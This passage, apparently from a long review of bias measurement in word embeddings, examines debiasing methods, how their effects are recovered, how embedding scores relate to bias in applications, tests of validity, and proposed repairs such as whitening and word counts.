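Because g · g = 1, the new vector's projection on g is zero. In the made-up example from the first section, "librarian" was (0, 2), "she" was (3, 4) and "he" was (4, 3). The component of "librarian" along the gender direction is (−1, 1). Subtracting it leaves (1, 1), which has a dot product of 7 with each pronoun.

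Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the gender direction from words that should be neutral, such as "nurse", but not from words like "queen", and rescaled the resulting vectors to length 1. They also adjusted pairs of gendered words so that every neutral word was equally close to both members of a pair. Later papers call the result Hard-Debiased. In 2018, Zhao and colleagues introduced GN-GloVe, whose training pushes gender information into the last number of each vector so that users can drop it.

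### Recovering the old scores

Gonen and Goldberg tested whether words that scored as male or female before debiasing could still be told apart in these two embeddings. They labelled each word by its original score. First, they used a clustering algorithm to sort the vectors of the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two groups without the labels. Second, they correlated each word's original score with the share of male-scored words among its nearest neighbours. Third, they trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most gendered words and used it to predict the labels of the other 4,000.

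| Test | Before Hard-Debiased | After | Before GN-GloVe | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering, share of words in the right group | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Neighbour correlation, whole vocabulary | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

Guessing would give about 50% in the clustering and classifier tests. Gonen and Goldberg also repeated the three gender WEATs with male and female first names, and all the associations remained significant in both embeddings, though one only barely (p = 0.047). They concluded that debiasing mostly hides the bias.

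The remaining differences may partly reflect topic. The most male words included "rookie", "journeyman" and "training camp", and the most female included "mums", "bra" and "breastfeeding". A classifier could separate many of these just by distinguishing sport from clothing and childcare. Gonen and Goldberg didn't repeat the tests with a direction unrelated to gender, such as "river" minus "engine". Words at opposite ends of that direction would probably also differ in topic, so it is hard to tell how much of the 88.9% accuracy is specific to gender.

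The results suggest that gender scores aren't mostly noise, at least for strongly gendered words. The rest of a word's vector predicts whether the word had scored as male or female, which it couldn't do if the word's component along the gender direction were random.

Some algebra shows why so much survives. Take two vectors of length 1 with components a and b along g. After projection, their cosine is

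(old cosine − ab) / √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

Removing the gender direction leaves even two strongly gendered words almost as close to each other as before. If "nurse" and "receptionist" have a cosine of 0.50 and each has a component of 0.3 along the gender direction, removing that direction changes their cosine to (0.50 − 0.09)/0.91, or 0.45. A component of 0.3 is large because, for the pair (woman, man) in the Google News embedding, it corresponds to a DB/WA score of about 0.2, nearly four standard deviations from the average.

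### A theorem in favour of projection

A proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues seems to contradict this. It shows that, under certain conditions, removing the gender direction by projection is equivalent to training on a perfectly unbiased corpus.

The theorem applies their earlier definition of an unbiased word (equal table entries for x and y) to every pair (x, y) in a chosen set. Suppose one removes from a word's vector everything that lies in the space spanned by the differences x − y. The new vector w₀ then satisfies w₀ · (x − y) = 0 for every pair. If x′ = λx for every word, as in the derivation of RIPA, it follows that

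w₀ · x′ − w₀ · y′ = λ w₀ · (x − y) = 0

The two table entries that the new vector implies are therefore equal. The proof needs four conditions:

- The embedding must reproduce its table without error, and the neighbour vectors must be proportional to the centre vectors. As the mathematical analysis showed, real embeddings don't meet either requirement.
- Nobody may normalise the vectors first. In the example where "he" was twice as long, (8, 6), projection turns "librarian" into (−0.69, 1.72). Its RIPA score is then zero, but its DB/WA score is +0.26, up from +0.20.
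- The projection must remove the whole space that the pairs span, which can have as many dimensions as there are pairs. Removing only the first principal component is not enough.
- The guarantee covers only the chosen pairs. Debiasing "nurse" with (woman, man) promises nothing about (policewoman, policeman), because the two differences may point in different directions.

The Hard-Debiased embedding violates two of these conditions, since Bolukbasi and colleagues normalised the vectors and removed a single principal component. But Gonen and Goldberg's findings would remain even if it met all four. Under the theorem, the entries for "nurse" with "she" and "nurse" with "he" become equal, but the similarity between "nurse" and "receptionist" drops only by the small amount calculated above. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves say that debiasing with a handful of pairs doesn't erase every trace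 of gender, and suggest this as a reason the clusters survive.

Both results can be true because the two papers define "unbiased" differently. For Ethayarajh and colleagues, it means balanced first-order association with a few chosen words. Gonen and Goldberg also require that a word not resemble other stereotyped words, which depends largely on second-order association. If "nurse" appeared equally often near "she" and "he" in a corpus but shared most of its other neighbours with "midwife", the corpus would be unbiased by the theorem's definition, but "nurse" would still be close to other words associated with women.

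### Removing more than one direction

One response is to remove more directions. In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) computed the principal components of the difference vectors between gendered word pairs and removed them one after another from GloVe, word2vec and FastText embeddings.

The first component held about 48% of the variation among the difference vectors, the first five nearly 80% and the first ten over 93%. The 48% is close to what we would expect from the angles between pairs. Zhang and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.5 between the difference vectors of their ten pairs. If many difference vectors of equal length all had that cosine with each other, their shared direction would hold about half of their variation.

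Removing the first component reduced direct bias to almost zero in all three embeddings. This is almost guaranteed, because direct bias measures projection onto nearly the same direction. As more components were removed, WEAT associations changed slowly and unevenly, and sometimes rose. The vectors also moved further from their original positions and words lost more of their old neighbours, so each extra step removed some information about meaning.

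Another response is to choose a better direction to remove, since the difference between "she" and "he" may not be the one that best separates male-scored words from female-scored ones. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, used differences between the average vectors of 7,500 words of each kind. They added a neutral group and removed the differences between all three averages. After that, a linear classifier, which can only draw flat boundaries, sorted words into the three groups with 34% accuracy, where guessing gives 33%.

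A classifier that could draw curved boundaries still reached 81.6%, because groups with equal averages can still differ in other ways. For example, if the female-scored words lay in a tight ball and the male-scored words in a shell around it, both groups would have the same average, but a curved boundary would separate them perfectly. Haghighatkhah and colleagues also found that a word's original gender could still be predicted from its neighbours about as well as after an older method that uses 10 to 15 projections.

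Deleting gendered words from the text has similar limits. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) used 24,000 synthetic CVs, half of them for women. A classifier using GloVe vectors identified the candidate's gender 97.6% of the time from the full biographies and a few other CV details. Without names, pronouns and titles, it was still right 75.7% of the time. Across nine embedding models, including two recent ones from OpenAI, accuracy on the edited biographies ranged from 74.5% to 80.2%. These classifiers used whole biographies, so their accuracy is weak evidence about any single word's vector.

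### When debiasing made a classifier less fair

Gonen and Goldberg worried that recruitment software could still use the gender information left in debiased vectors. Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi tested this on a related task in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (2019). Using 397,340 short online biographies, they trained classifiers to predict which of 28 occupations each person had.

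They measured bias by comparing how often the classifier correctly identified the occupations of women and men in the same job. If it correctly labelled 70% of female surgeons and 80% of male surgeons, the gap for surgeons would be 0.10. They averaged this gap over all occupations. They also tested how well a second classifier could predict a person's gender from the first classifier's internal representation of the biography. Always guessing the more common gender would be right about 54% of the time.

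| Version | Occupation accuracy | Average gap | Gender guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 81.8% | 0.091 | 86% |
| Gendered words deleted from the text | 80.4% | 0.070 | 68% |
| Standard debiasing | 80.7% | 0.119 | 88% |
| Strong debiasing | 81.7% | 0.069 | 66% |

Standard debiasing set the scores of neutral words to zero and left those of "he" and "she" unchanged, and the gap grew by almost a third. Prost and colleagues think this happened because about 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and their small, inconsistent gender components had partly obscured the clear signal from the pronouns. Removing those components made it easier for the classifier to detect a person's gender.

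Strong debiasing removed the gender direction from every word, including the pronouns, and gave both members of each gendered pair the same vector. Most of the improvement came from merging the pairs. Merging alone lowered the gap to 0.080, while removing the direction from every word without merging raised it slightly, to 0.103. Prost and colleagues give one figure per version, so random variation between training runs could explain the smaller differences. Still, an embedding in which all neutral words score zero can clearly produce a less fair classifier than the original.

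### Do the scores predict bias in applications?

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, asked more broadly whether bias in software rises and falls with the WEAT effect size of the embedding it is built on. They trained hundreds of models for two tasks, using word2vec and FastText embeddings.

One task was coreference resolution, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to. A biased system does better on "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" than on the same sentence with "she". The other task was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets, where bias means doing better on tweets aimed at one group than at another.

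To vary the embeddings' bias, they removed stereotyped or counter-stereotyped sentences from the training text, or moved chosen words closer together or further apart after training. They avoided projection because they expected it to change WEAT scores without changing how the applications behave.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no relationship between bias in word embeddings and bias in applications that held across tasks, languages and training methods. For coreference, the correlation was moderate and positive with word2vec but absent with FastText. For English hate speech detection, the correlation with one of the two bias measures was positive when they edited the vectors and negative when they edited the text. They advise engineers to test applications directly.

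Part of this failure came from comparing different stereotypes. WEAT compared words for careers, mathematics and science with words for family and the arts, while the coreference test used occupations such as "secretary". *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* repeated the experiment with WEAT lists taken from the application's test sentences. The correlation with coreference bias rose from between −0.22 and 0.11 with the original lists to between 0.83 and 0.91. For hate speech, it stayed between −0.14 and 0.33 even with matched lists.

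These high correlations are also limited in what they can show, because the researchers used an expanded version of the matched lists to change the embeddings. That edit, aimed at the same words, affected both the WEAT scores and the application's results. Even when the WEAT score was zero, the coreference system still did better on stereotyped sentences, by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In language models, the correlation between internal bias and application bias can also depend on the test data. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), a measure of internal bias that had correlated strongly with application bias had almost no correlation with it (r² = 0.025) when the researchers used a different dataset to compute the internal measure. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) compared 19 language models and found that internal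 and application measures don't necessarily correlate even after correcting for mismatches between them.

### "Person" and "he"

Dawkins (2021), in *Marked Attribute Bias in Natural Language Inference*, found an effect that existing embedding measures missed. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. "A person prepared a meal" implies neither "He prepared a meal" nor "She prepared a meal", but a model using GloVe vectors gave a 93% probability that the "He" sentence followed and a 24% probability that the "She" sentence did. The model treated male as the default and female as an extra attribute that needs to be stated, or marked.

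Dawkins measured the size of this error for 16 embeddings, most of them debiased in some way, and correlated it with five measures of bias in the embedding. The correlation was 0.10 for direct bias, 0.18 for clustering, 0.22 for recovering gender with a classifier, 0.09 for the SemBias analogies and 0.43 for how close words are to others that share their gender association. With only 16 embeddings, these figures are very imprecise. The 95% interval for direct bias runs from about −0.41 to 0.57, so a moderate relationship remains possible.

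A new measure did better, with a correlation of 0.67. It uses several directions, taken from the differences between 100 female and 100 male first names. But Dawkins chose the number of directions using the same 16 embeddings, which probably inflates the correlation.

Direct bias predicts this error poorly, which makes sense because it averages the gender scores of neutral words, while the error depends on how the model relates "person" to "he" and "she". When the model used one embedding that had lost most of its gender information, it treated the two pronouns almost identically by wrongly concluding that the person was "he" in one sentence and "she" in the other, each with a probability of about 87%.

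### Recent work on language models

Later studies of language models still disagree. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) measured a model's own bias and its bias in later tasks the same way, and found that the first carries over to the second. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reports no reliable link between a model's associations and its decisions. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025), three kinds of projection greatly reduced how far Llama models relied on occupational stereotypes when interpreting pronouns, but two of them also made the models rely less on facts, such as that a waitress is a woman.

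*Guilt by Association* offers a more direct link to static gender scores. Its 124 concepts, such as a cosmetics store, all had GloVe scores that matched their stereotype. When a prompt mentioned someone walking past a female-associated place or thing, nine language models predicted that the person was female 34.8% of the time, up from 14.2% without the mention. The researchers picked concepts with clear stereotypes, so this shows that GloVe scores and model predictions agree in direction in easy cases. They did not test whether a higher score goes with a larger shift in predictions.

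The application tests may also be unreliable. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten such tests to ten leading models, and the tests disagreed about which models were more biased. Unreliable measures weaken the observed correlation. If an embedding score and an application test each have a reliability of 0.5, a perfect correlation between what they measure will appear as only 0.5.

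### Why prediction is a separate question

A gender score may describe the training text accurately even if it doesn't predict an application's behaviour. A hate-speech detector, for example, learns from thousands of labelled tweets as well as from the embeddings, and it may not use a difference between "nurse" and "surgeon" that is irrelevant to its task. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues likewise advise against using WEAT to judge models but still consider it a good way to describe human texts.

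"Application bias" also covers several things. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, separate how a system treats words about a group from how well it works for members of that group. They imagine four groups, from the north, east, south and west, each of which uses the name of one other group as an insult. Southerners use "northern" this way. If an engineer makes "northern" neutral, the system gets worse at recognising complaints by southerners, and northerners gain nothing because they never use the word. Removing a real association can therefore fail to make the system work equally well for everyone.

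A successful prediction would be equally weak evidence about the text, because software uses only the vectors, whatever produced them. If training exaggerated the link between "nurse" and "she", or if word frequency pushed "engineer" towards "he", a coreference system would pick up that distortion along with any real association. The WEAT effect size could then predict the system's errors very well, even though part of what it measured was never in the corpus.

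## What a valid measure would have to show, and how proposed repairs fare

If a gender score can predict a program's errors and still describe the training text badly, researchers need other grounds for trusting it. Psychologists and political scientists have long faced the same problem with quantities that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence. Jacobs and Wallach brought methods from those fields into computer science in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), and van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues applied them to bias in language technology in *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022).

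### Kinds of validity

Both papers start by separating a construct, what a researcher wants to know about, from its operationalisation, the procedure meant to measure it. For example, the stereotype about nurses is a construct, and the DB/WA score of "nurse" is an operationalisation of it.

Jacobs and Wallach use a case from US healthcare to show how a measure can go wrong. Hospitals chose patients for extra care with software that used the cost of a patient's care to estimate how much care the patient needed. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of white patients with the same needs, and only 18% of the patients selected were Black. A gender score may be related to stereotypes but also depend on word frequency, just as cost was related to need but also depended on access.

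Validity is a matter of degree and depends on what a measure is used for. As Van der Wal and colleagues point out, evidence that a score describes the bias inside a model doesn't show that it measures the bias of a society.

A measure has content validity if it covers the whole construct and nothing else. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that gender bias has at least two parts, stereotypes and "male-as-norm" bias, the habit of treating men as the default. DB/WA combines both in one number. A score of −0.05 for "surgeon" could mean that writers think of surgeons as men, or that they write "he" for anyone whose gender they don't know.

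Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure creates false confidence. Two scores for the risk of reoffending will agree if both count arrests, even though arrests aren't the same as crimes. Agreement between word2vec and GloVe scores has the same weakness. Employment figures are an imperfect standard too. Van der Wal and colleagues note that people may see a job as male even if more women do it, and that a job with a small imbalance can carry a strong stereotype.

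A measure has discriminant validity if it doesn't correlate with things it isn't supposed to measure. Van der Wal and colleagues note that a German gender score could easily pick up grammatical gender instead of a stereotype. For English, word frequency and baseball are better-documented confounds. Scores can also correlate because the same formula produced them. If an embedding's gender scores for occupations matched its "rich minus poor" scores more closely than they matched people's gender ratings, much of the pattern might come from the method.

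A measure has predictive validity if it predicts related facts that were not used to construct it. For instance, scores from one year of a newspaper might predict which pronoun its writers use for an unnamed surgeon the following year. Jacobs and Wallach treat predictive validity mainly as evidence that a measure is useful, and less as evidence of what it measures.

### Seven tests for a gender score

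Applied to gender scores, these ideas lead to seven concrete tests.

1. The researcher says what "stereotype" means before computing anything: which words occur together, what a text conveys to readers, or what people believe. Jacobs and Wallach accept that a contested concept can be measured, provided that the researcher says which understanding of it is in use.
2. Reasonable base pairs agree. The researcher chooses the pairs in advance, splits them at random into two halves and scores every word with each half. Most words should keep their sign and their approximate rank.
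3. On shuffled text, every score is zero apart from noise. The shuffled scores also provide a yardstick. If "surgeon" scores −0.05 in the real text and between −0.06 and −0.03 in 20 shuffled versions, the real score says nothing about surgeons.
4. The score stays the same when only word counts change, for example when "he" becomes rarer but the mix of words around it doesn't.
5. The score responds by degrees to stereotyped text. After a researcher inserts 100, 200 and then 400 sentences that link a job with women, its score should become more female at each step, and sentences with the opposite message should reverse the change. Van der Wal and colleagues similarly suggest training models that differ in bias by design.
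6. The score agrees with readers or surveys beyond what frequency explains. In a regression that also includes word frequency, the score should still help to predict people's answers.
7. Each word's score comes with a margin of error.

Which evidence matters most depends on what the score is said to measure. A claim about what a text conveys should be tested with readers, and a claim about what people believe should be tested with a survey. The survey should include words from the middle of the scale, since Joseph and Morgan found that embeddings do best on the extremes. A claim about patterns of mention requires neither readers nor a survey, but the score should match counts from the text. Even a score that passes these tests may not support statements like "twice as stereotyped", because van der Wal and colleagues see no reason to assume that equal differences in a bias score reflect equal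 differences in bias.

A margin of error has to combine several sources of variation. Suppose a word's DB/WA score averages −0.06 over ten pairs. By the earlier estimate, the pair-specific part of an ordinary word's score has a standard deviation of about 0.037, which averaging over ten pairs reduces to 0.037/√10, or 0.012. If retraining on resampled documents adds a standard deviation of 0.015, the total is √(0.012² + 0.015²), or 0.019, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.10 to −0.02. If the same score came from a single pair, the interval would run from −0.14 to +0.02, which includes zero, so the word might not lean male. Neither interval accounts for error shared by all the pairs.

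None of the studies described so far applied all seven tests to a single measure. Several researchers have proposed repairs that might help a score pass some of the tests.

### Averaging many pairs

The correlation between the average over several pairs and the part that all the pairs share is the square root of Cronbach's alpha. If every two pairs correlate at 0.5, roughly the value for the gender pairs in the Google News embedding, this correlation is 0.71 for one pair, 0.91 for five, 0.95 for ten and 0.98 for 23. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first five or ten pairs. Adding pairs takes almost no computation, but a longer list soon needs odd or dated words such as "gal", which may add more noise than they remove.

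Averaging helps with agreement between pairs but does little to help the scores pass the tests on shuffled text and word counts. Valentini and colleagues still found male scores in shuffled Wikipedia after averaging over eight words for each gender.

### Choosing better axes

Another approach is to check the pairs first and keep the ones that work well together. *Anchoring race* does this for race in embeddings of US news, South African news and Wikipedia. It looks for sets of names that define a stable direction, using one statistic based on how consistently the difference vectors point the same way and another based on their principal components. Sub-Saharan African names set against European ones gave more stable directions than other categories, while American names worked less well across embeddings.

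The researchers then compared the embeddings with ratings from 26 people of how strongly each name was associated with Africa and with Europe. Agreement among the raters was moderate (0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The ratings correlated most strongly with the embedding scores for sub-Saharan African and European names. This is good evidence that the ends of the axis are in the right place, but weaker evidence about the words a researcher would want to score. Similarly, confirming that "sister" scores as female does little to show that the score for "surgeon" is valid.

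Selecting pairs for consistency also risks favoring near-duplicates. Van der Wal and colleagues observe that a test made of copies of one question would be perfectly consistent. The pairs (she, he), (She, He) and (her, his) may score well on consistency for the same reason. A researcher who kept only these would lose what (mother, father) adds about family roles, and the scores would still reflect any link between male pronouns and sport.

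*Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space* (2024) combines word pairs with human ratings so that each might reduce the noise in the other. Ratings used to set the direction can't also serve as independent evidence for it, so a researcher would have to hold back some rated words for testing. The method is also of little use for text from 1910 unless someone collected suitable ratings at the time.

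### Formal requirements for a score

Schröder and colleagues proposed two mathematical requirements for any cosine-based score. A score is trustworthy if it indicates no bias only when a word has the same average cosine with each group of gendered words. When the score covers a group of target words, this must hold for each of them, so that opposite biases can't cancel. A score is comparable if its highest and lowest possible values don't depend on the gendered words chosen.

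They proved that each of the common measures fails one requirement. The WA score of a single word is trustworthy but not comparable. To see why, let a be the average of the normalised female vectors and b the average of the normalised male ones. Then

WA(w) = cos(w, a − b) × ‖a − b‖

so the score can never exceed ‖a − b‖. For (woman, man) in the Google News embedding, whose cosine is 0.77, the limit is 0.68. A pair with a cosine of 0.5 would have a limit of 1. The same score of 0.2 would be 29% of the maximum for one pair and 20% for the other. Schröder and colleagues report lengths from 0.198 to 5.206 for different language models, though averages of normalised vectors can't differ by more than 2, so they probably didn't normalise the vectors for this comparison.

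Dividing WA by ‖a − b‖ gives cos(w, a − b), which lies between −1 and 1 and is zero exactly when WA is zero, so it meets both requirements for single words.

The WEAT effect size is comparable but not trustworthy, because biases within a group can cancel. Direct bias is also comparable but not trustworthy when researchers take the gender direction from a principal component. A small example based on the proof shows why. Suppose the difference vectors of two base pairs are (2, 4) and (2, −4), which agree on the first number and disagree on the second. Their average, (2, 0), keeps the agreement. But a principal component follows the greatest variation and ignores signs, so it points along (0, 1), where the pairs disagree. A word at (0, 3) would then seem strongly gendered, although its average cosine with the female words equals its average cosine with the male ones.

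Schröder and colleagues found something similar with 25 gender pairs in the language model BERT. The first principal component mostly reflected two unusual pairs, and removing those two made it match the other 23 much better. They recommend checking how well each pair correlates with the component before using it.

These requirements are easy to meet and rule out some serious mistakes, but they concern only the formula. A score can meet both exactly and still fail the tests on word frequency, because common words would still score as male in shuffled text.

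### Whitening the vectors

Whitening, the correction that Ono and colleagues applied before running WEAT, changes the embedding and leaves the formula alone. They subtract the average vector and then rescale the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction:

new w = Σ^(−1/2) (w − μ)

Here μ is the average vector and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the vectors vary in each direction. Suppose two words are at (4, 1) and (4, −1) after subtracting the average, and the vocabulary has a standard deviation of 4 in the first direction and 1 in the second. The cosine of the two words is 15/17, or 0.88. Whitening moves them to (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0, because the words had seemed similar only due to the large variation in the first direction. Of the many transformations that equalise the variation, this one moves the vectors the least.

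Ono and colleagues tested whether whitened cosines capture meaning better by comparing them with people's ratings of how related two words are, taken from the standard list WordSim-353. They also repeated the three gender WEATs (career and family, mathematics and arts, science and arts). The last column shows which of these gained or lost statistical significance. The SimCSE models are versions of BERT and RoBERTa with extra training that tends to spread their vectors out.

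| Embedding or model | Average cosine of random vectors, before | Match with people's ratings, before | After whitening | Gender tests that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec (Google News) | 0.059 | 0.686 | 0.661 | Mathematics and science lost significance |
| GloVe | 0.192 | 0.477 | 0.586 | None |
| SimCSE (BERT) | 0.386 | 0.718 | 0.734 | Mathematics and science gained significance |
| SimCSE (RoBERTa) | 0.475 | 0.536 | 0.532 | None |
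| BERT | 0.821 | 0.560 | 0.658 | Science gained significance |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0.446 | 0.559 | None |
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 0.263 | 0.620 | None, but mathematics and science changed direction |

The case for whitening is strongest for GPT-2, where almost every vector originally pointed the same way. After whitening, its cosines matched people's ratings far better, and its effect size for mathematics and arts went from −0.58 to +0.69. For GloVe, whitening also improved the match with people's ratings, and the gender results still held.

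The Google News embedding matters most because so many gender-score studies use it, and it gives the least clear result. Its vectors were already well spread before whitening. Whitening made the match with people's ratings slightly worse on WordSim-353 and slightly better on a second list of word pairs (0.441 to 0.469). The career and family effect barely changed, from 1.89 to 1.81, but the other two gender tests were no longer significant. Since the match with people's ratings doesn't strongly favor either version of the embedding, the evidence for those two associations depends on an optional processing step.

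Whitening might also reduce the frequency artifact, because it shrinks the directions of greatest variation, and in SGNS two of these closely follow word frequency. Ono and colleagues did not test this, since none of their three experiments used shuffled text. But whitening also enlarges the weakest directions, some of which may contain mostly noise, and Ono and colleagues add a small constant to the calculation to keep these from growing too large. Whitening also requires a large sample of vectors (they used up to 100,000), and the choice of sample could affect a score.

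### Counting words instead

The most drastic repair drops the embedding and uses the log ratio of co-occurrence counts described in the mathematical analysis. There is better evidence for this measure than for any other repair that word frequency doesn't distort it. In shuffled text, its scores leaned slightly male but showed no clear trend with frequency. They also matched employment figures about as well as embedding scores did.

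Its margin of error also makes it possible to work out how much text a study needs. If a word occurs about equally often near the female and the male words, the 95% interval just excludes a neutral score at these counts:

| True ratio between the two rates | Occurrences needed near each gender's words |
|---|---|
| 2 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 47 |
| 1.2 | 231 |

These figures are optimistic because they treat every occurrence as independent, even though one long profile of a nurse might contain 16 occurrences. Resampling whole documents would give more accurate intervals.

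Counting also has limitations. The log ratio is undefined for a word that never occurs near "she" or never occurs near "he", unless the researcher adds a small amount to each count. It also leaves out second-order association and treats "male nurse" as evidence that "nurse" is associated with men. Van der Wal and colleagues classify word counts as a measure of bias in a dataset, which they distinguish from bias in a model. Counts therefore suit a historian studying newspapers, but not an engineer who needs to know what a model learned.

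### Does the scale need two ends?

All these repairs keep a single scale from male to female, with zero counted as neutral. Two recent papers question that design.

In *Whose Centre Holds?* (2026), researchers built race axes from African and European names in three embeddings and scored 180 everyday words that should have nothing to do with race. On a balanced axis, such words would average about zero. In an embedding of Wikipedia and news text, the average was between −0.24 and −0.31, and at least 99% of the words fell on the white side. The shift was much smaller in embeddings of South African news and Google News. The researchers also rebuilt the combined axis 1,000 times, each time from a random 80% of the names, and the average was on the white side every time in all three embeddings.

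They interpret this as evidence that text treats whiteness as the unmarked norm. Word frequency is the obvious alternative explanation, and they report that it explained less than 17% of the variation between words. That figure doesn't rule frequency out, because a regression across words explains why some lie further along the axis than others, whereas the finding is a shift that nearly all the words share. They also tried 189 rare words. The white shift remained strongest in the Wikipedia and news embedding, but it almost disappeared in the South African one, and Google News moved modestly towards the Black side for most sets of names. Frequency therefore seems to matter a good deal in two of the three embeddings. The choice of neutral words is also a weakness, because the five people who checked them agreed no better than chance on how neutral each word was.

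The same study found that one end of an axis can largely determine the scores. It compared each word's two-ended score with the word's closeness to each end separately. In Google News, closeness to the African end explained more of the variation in scores than closeness to the European end, by 53 percentage points on average for the combined names. In the South African embedding, the European end explained more, by 58 points. The end that explained more was usually the one for which closeness varied more from word to word.

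Simple arithmetic can produce a gap of this size. A two-ended score is a word's closeness to one end minus its closeness to the other. If the two closeness values are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.05, the first accounts for 0.0100/0.0125, or 80%, of the variance in the score, and the second for 20%. The score then mostly reflects how close a word is to one group, although it appears to weigh both equally.

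These results are about race, and the study didn't test gender. However, van der Wal and colleagues' male-as-norm bias would have a similar effect on gender scores. If texts treat men as the default, ordinary words may lie nearer the male end, in which case a score of zero would not be neutral. A researcher could easily check this by scoring a set of everyday words on the gender axis. They could then subtract those words' average score from every score, but this would also remove the male default, which they might want to study.

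Calado (2025), in *Some Myths About Bias*, draws on queer studies to make a conceptual objection to the design, arguing that a single score merges stereotypes, insulting language, and how rarely a text mentions a group. An association between women and motherhood, for example, may be a stereotype without being an insult. A lack of mentions can also be mistaken for hostility, as in Van Loon and colleagues' regional study, where Black names seemed disliked because they were rare.

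Calado also argues that a pair such as male and female looks symmetrical but hides an imbalance of power, and that its meaning depends partly on what it leaves out. A gender score can't represent people who are neither men nor women, so a text could change greatly in how it describes them without changing the score. Calado reports no experiment, and the argument doesn't show that the scores misrank "nurse" and "carpenter". Van der Wal and colleagues conclude more narrowly that a measure based on two genders supports only limited claims and that researchers should say so.

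One practical response is to report a word's closeness to female words and to male words as two numbers. This would separate "parent", which may be close to both, from "gravel", which is close to neither, and researchers could add a third number for other groups. But reporting the numbers separately makes the frequency problem worse. In the earlier shuffled-text example, a common word scored only −0.045 because its two cosines nearly cancelled. Reported separately, the cosines would be about 0.81 with "she" and 0.86 with "he", so the word would seem closely tied to both, although the text contained no associations.
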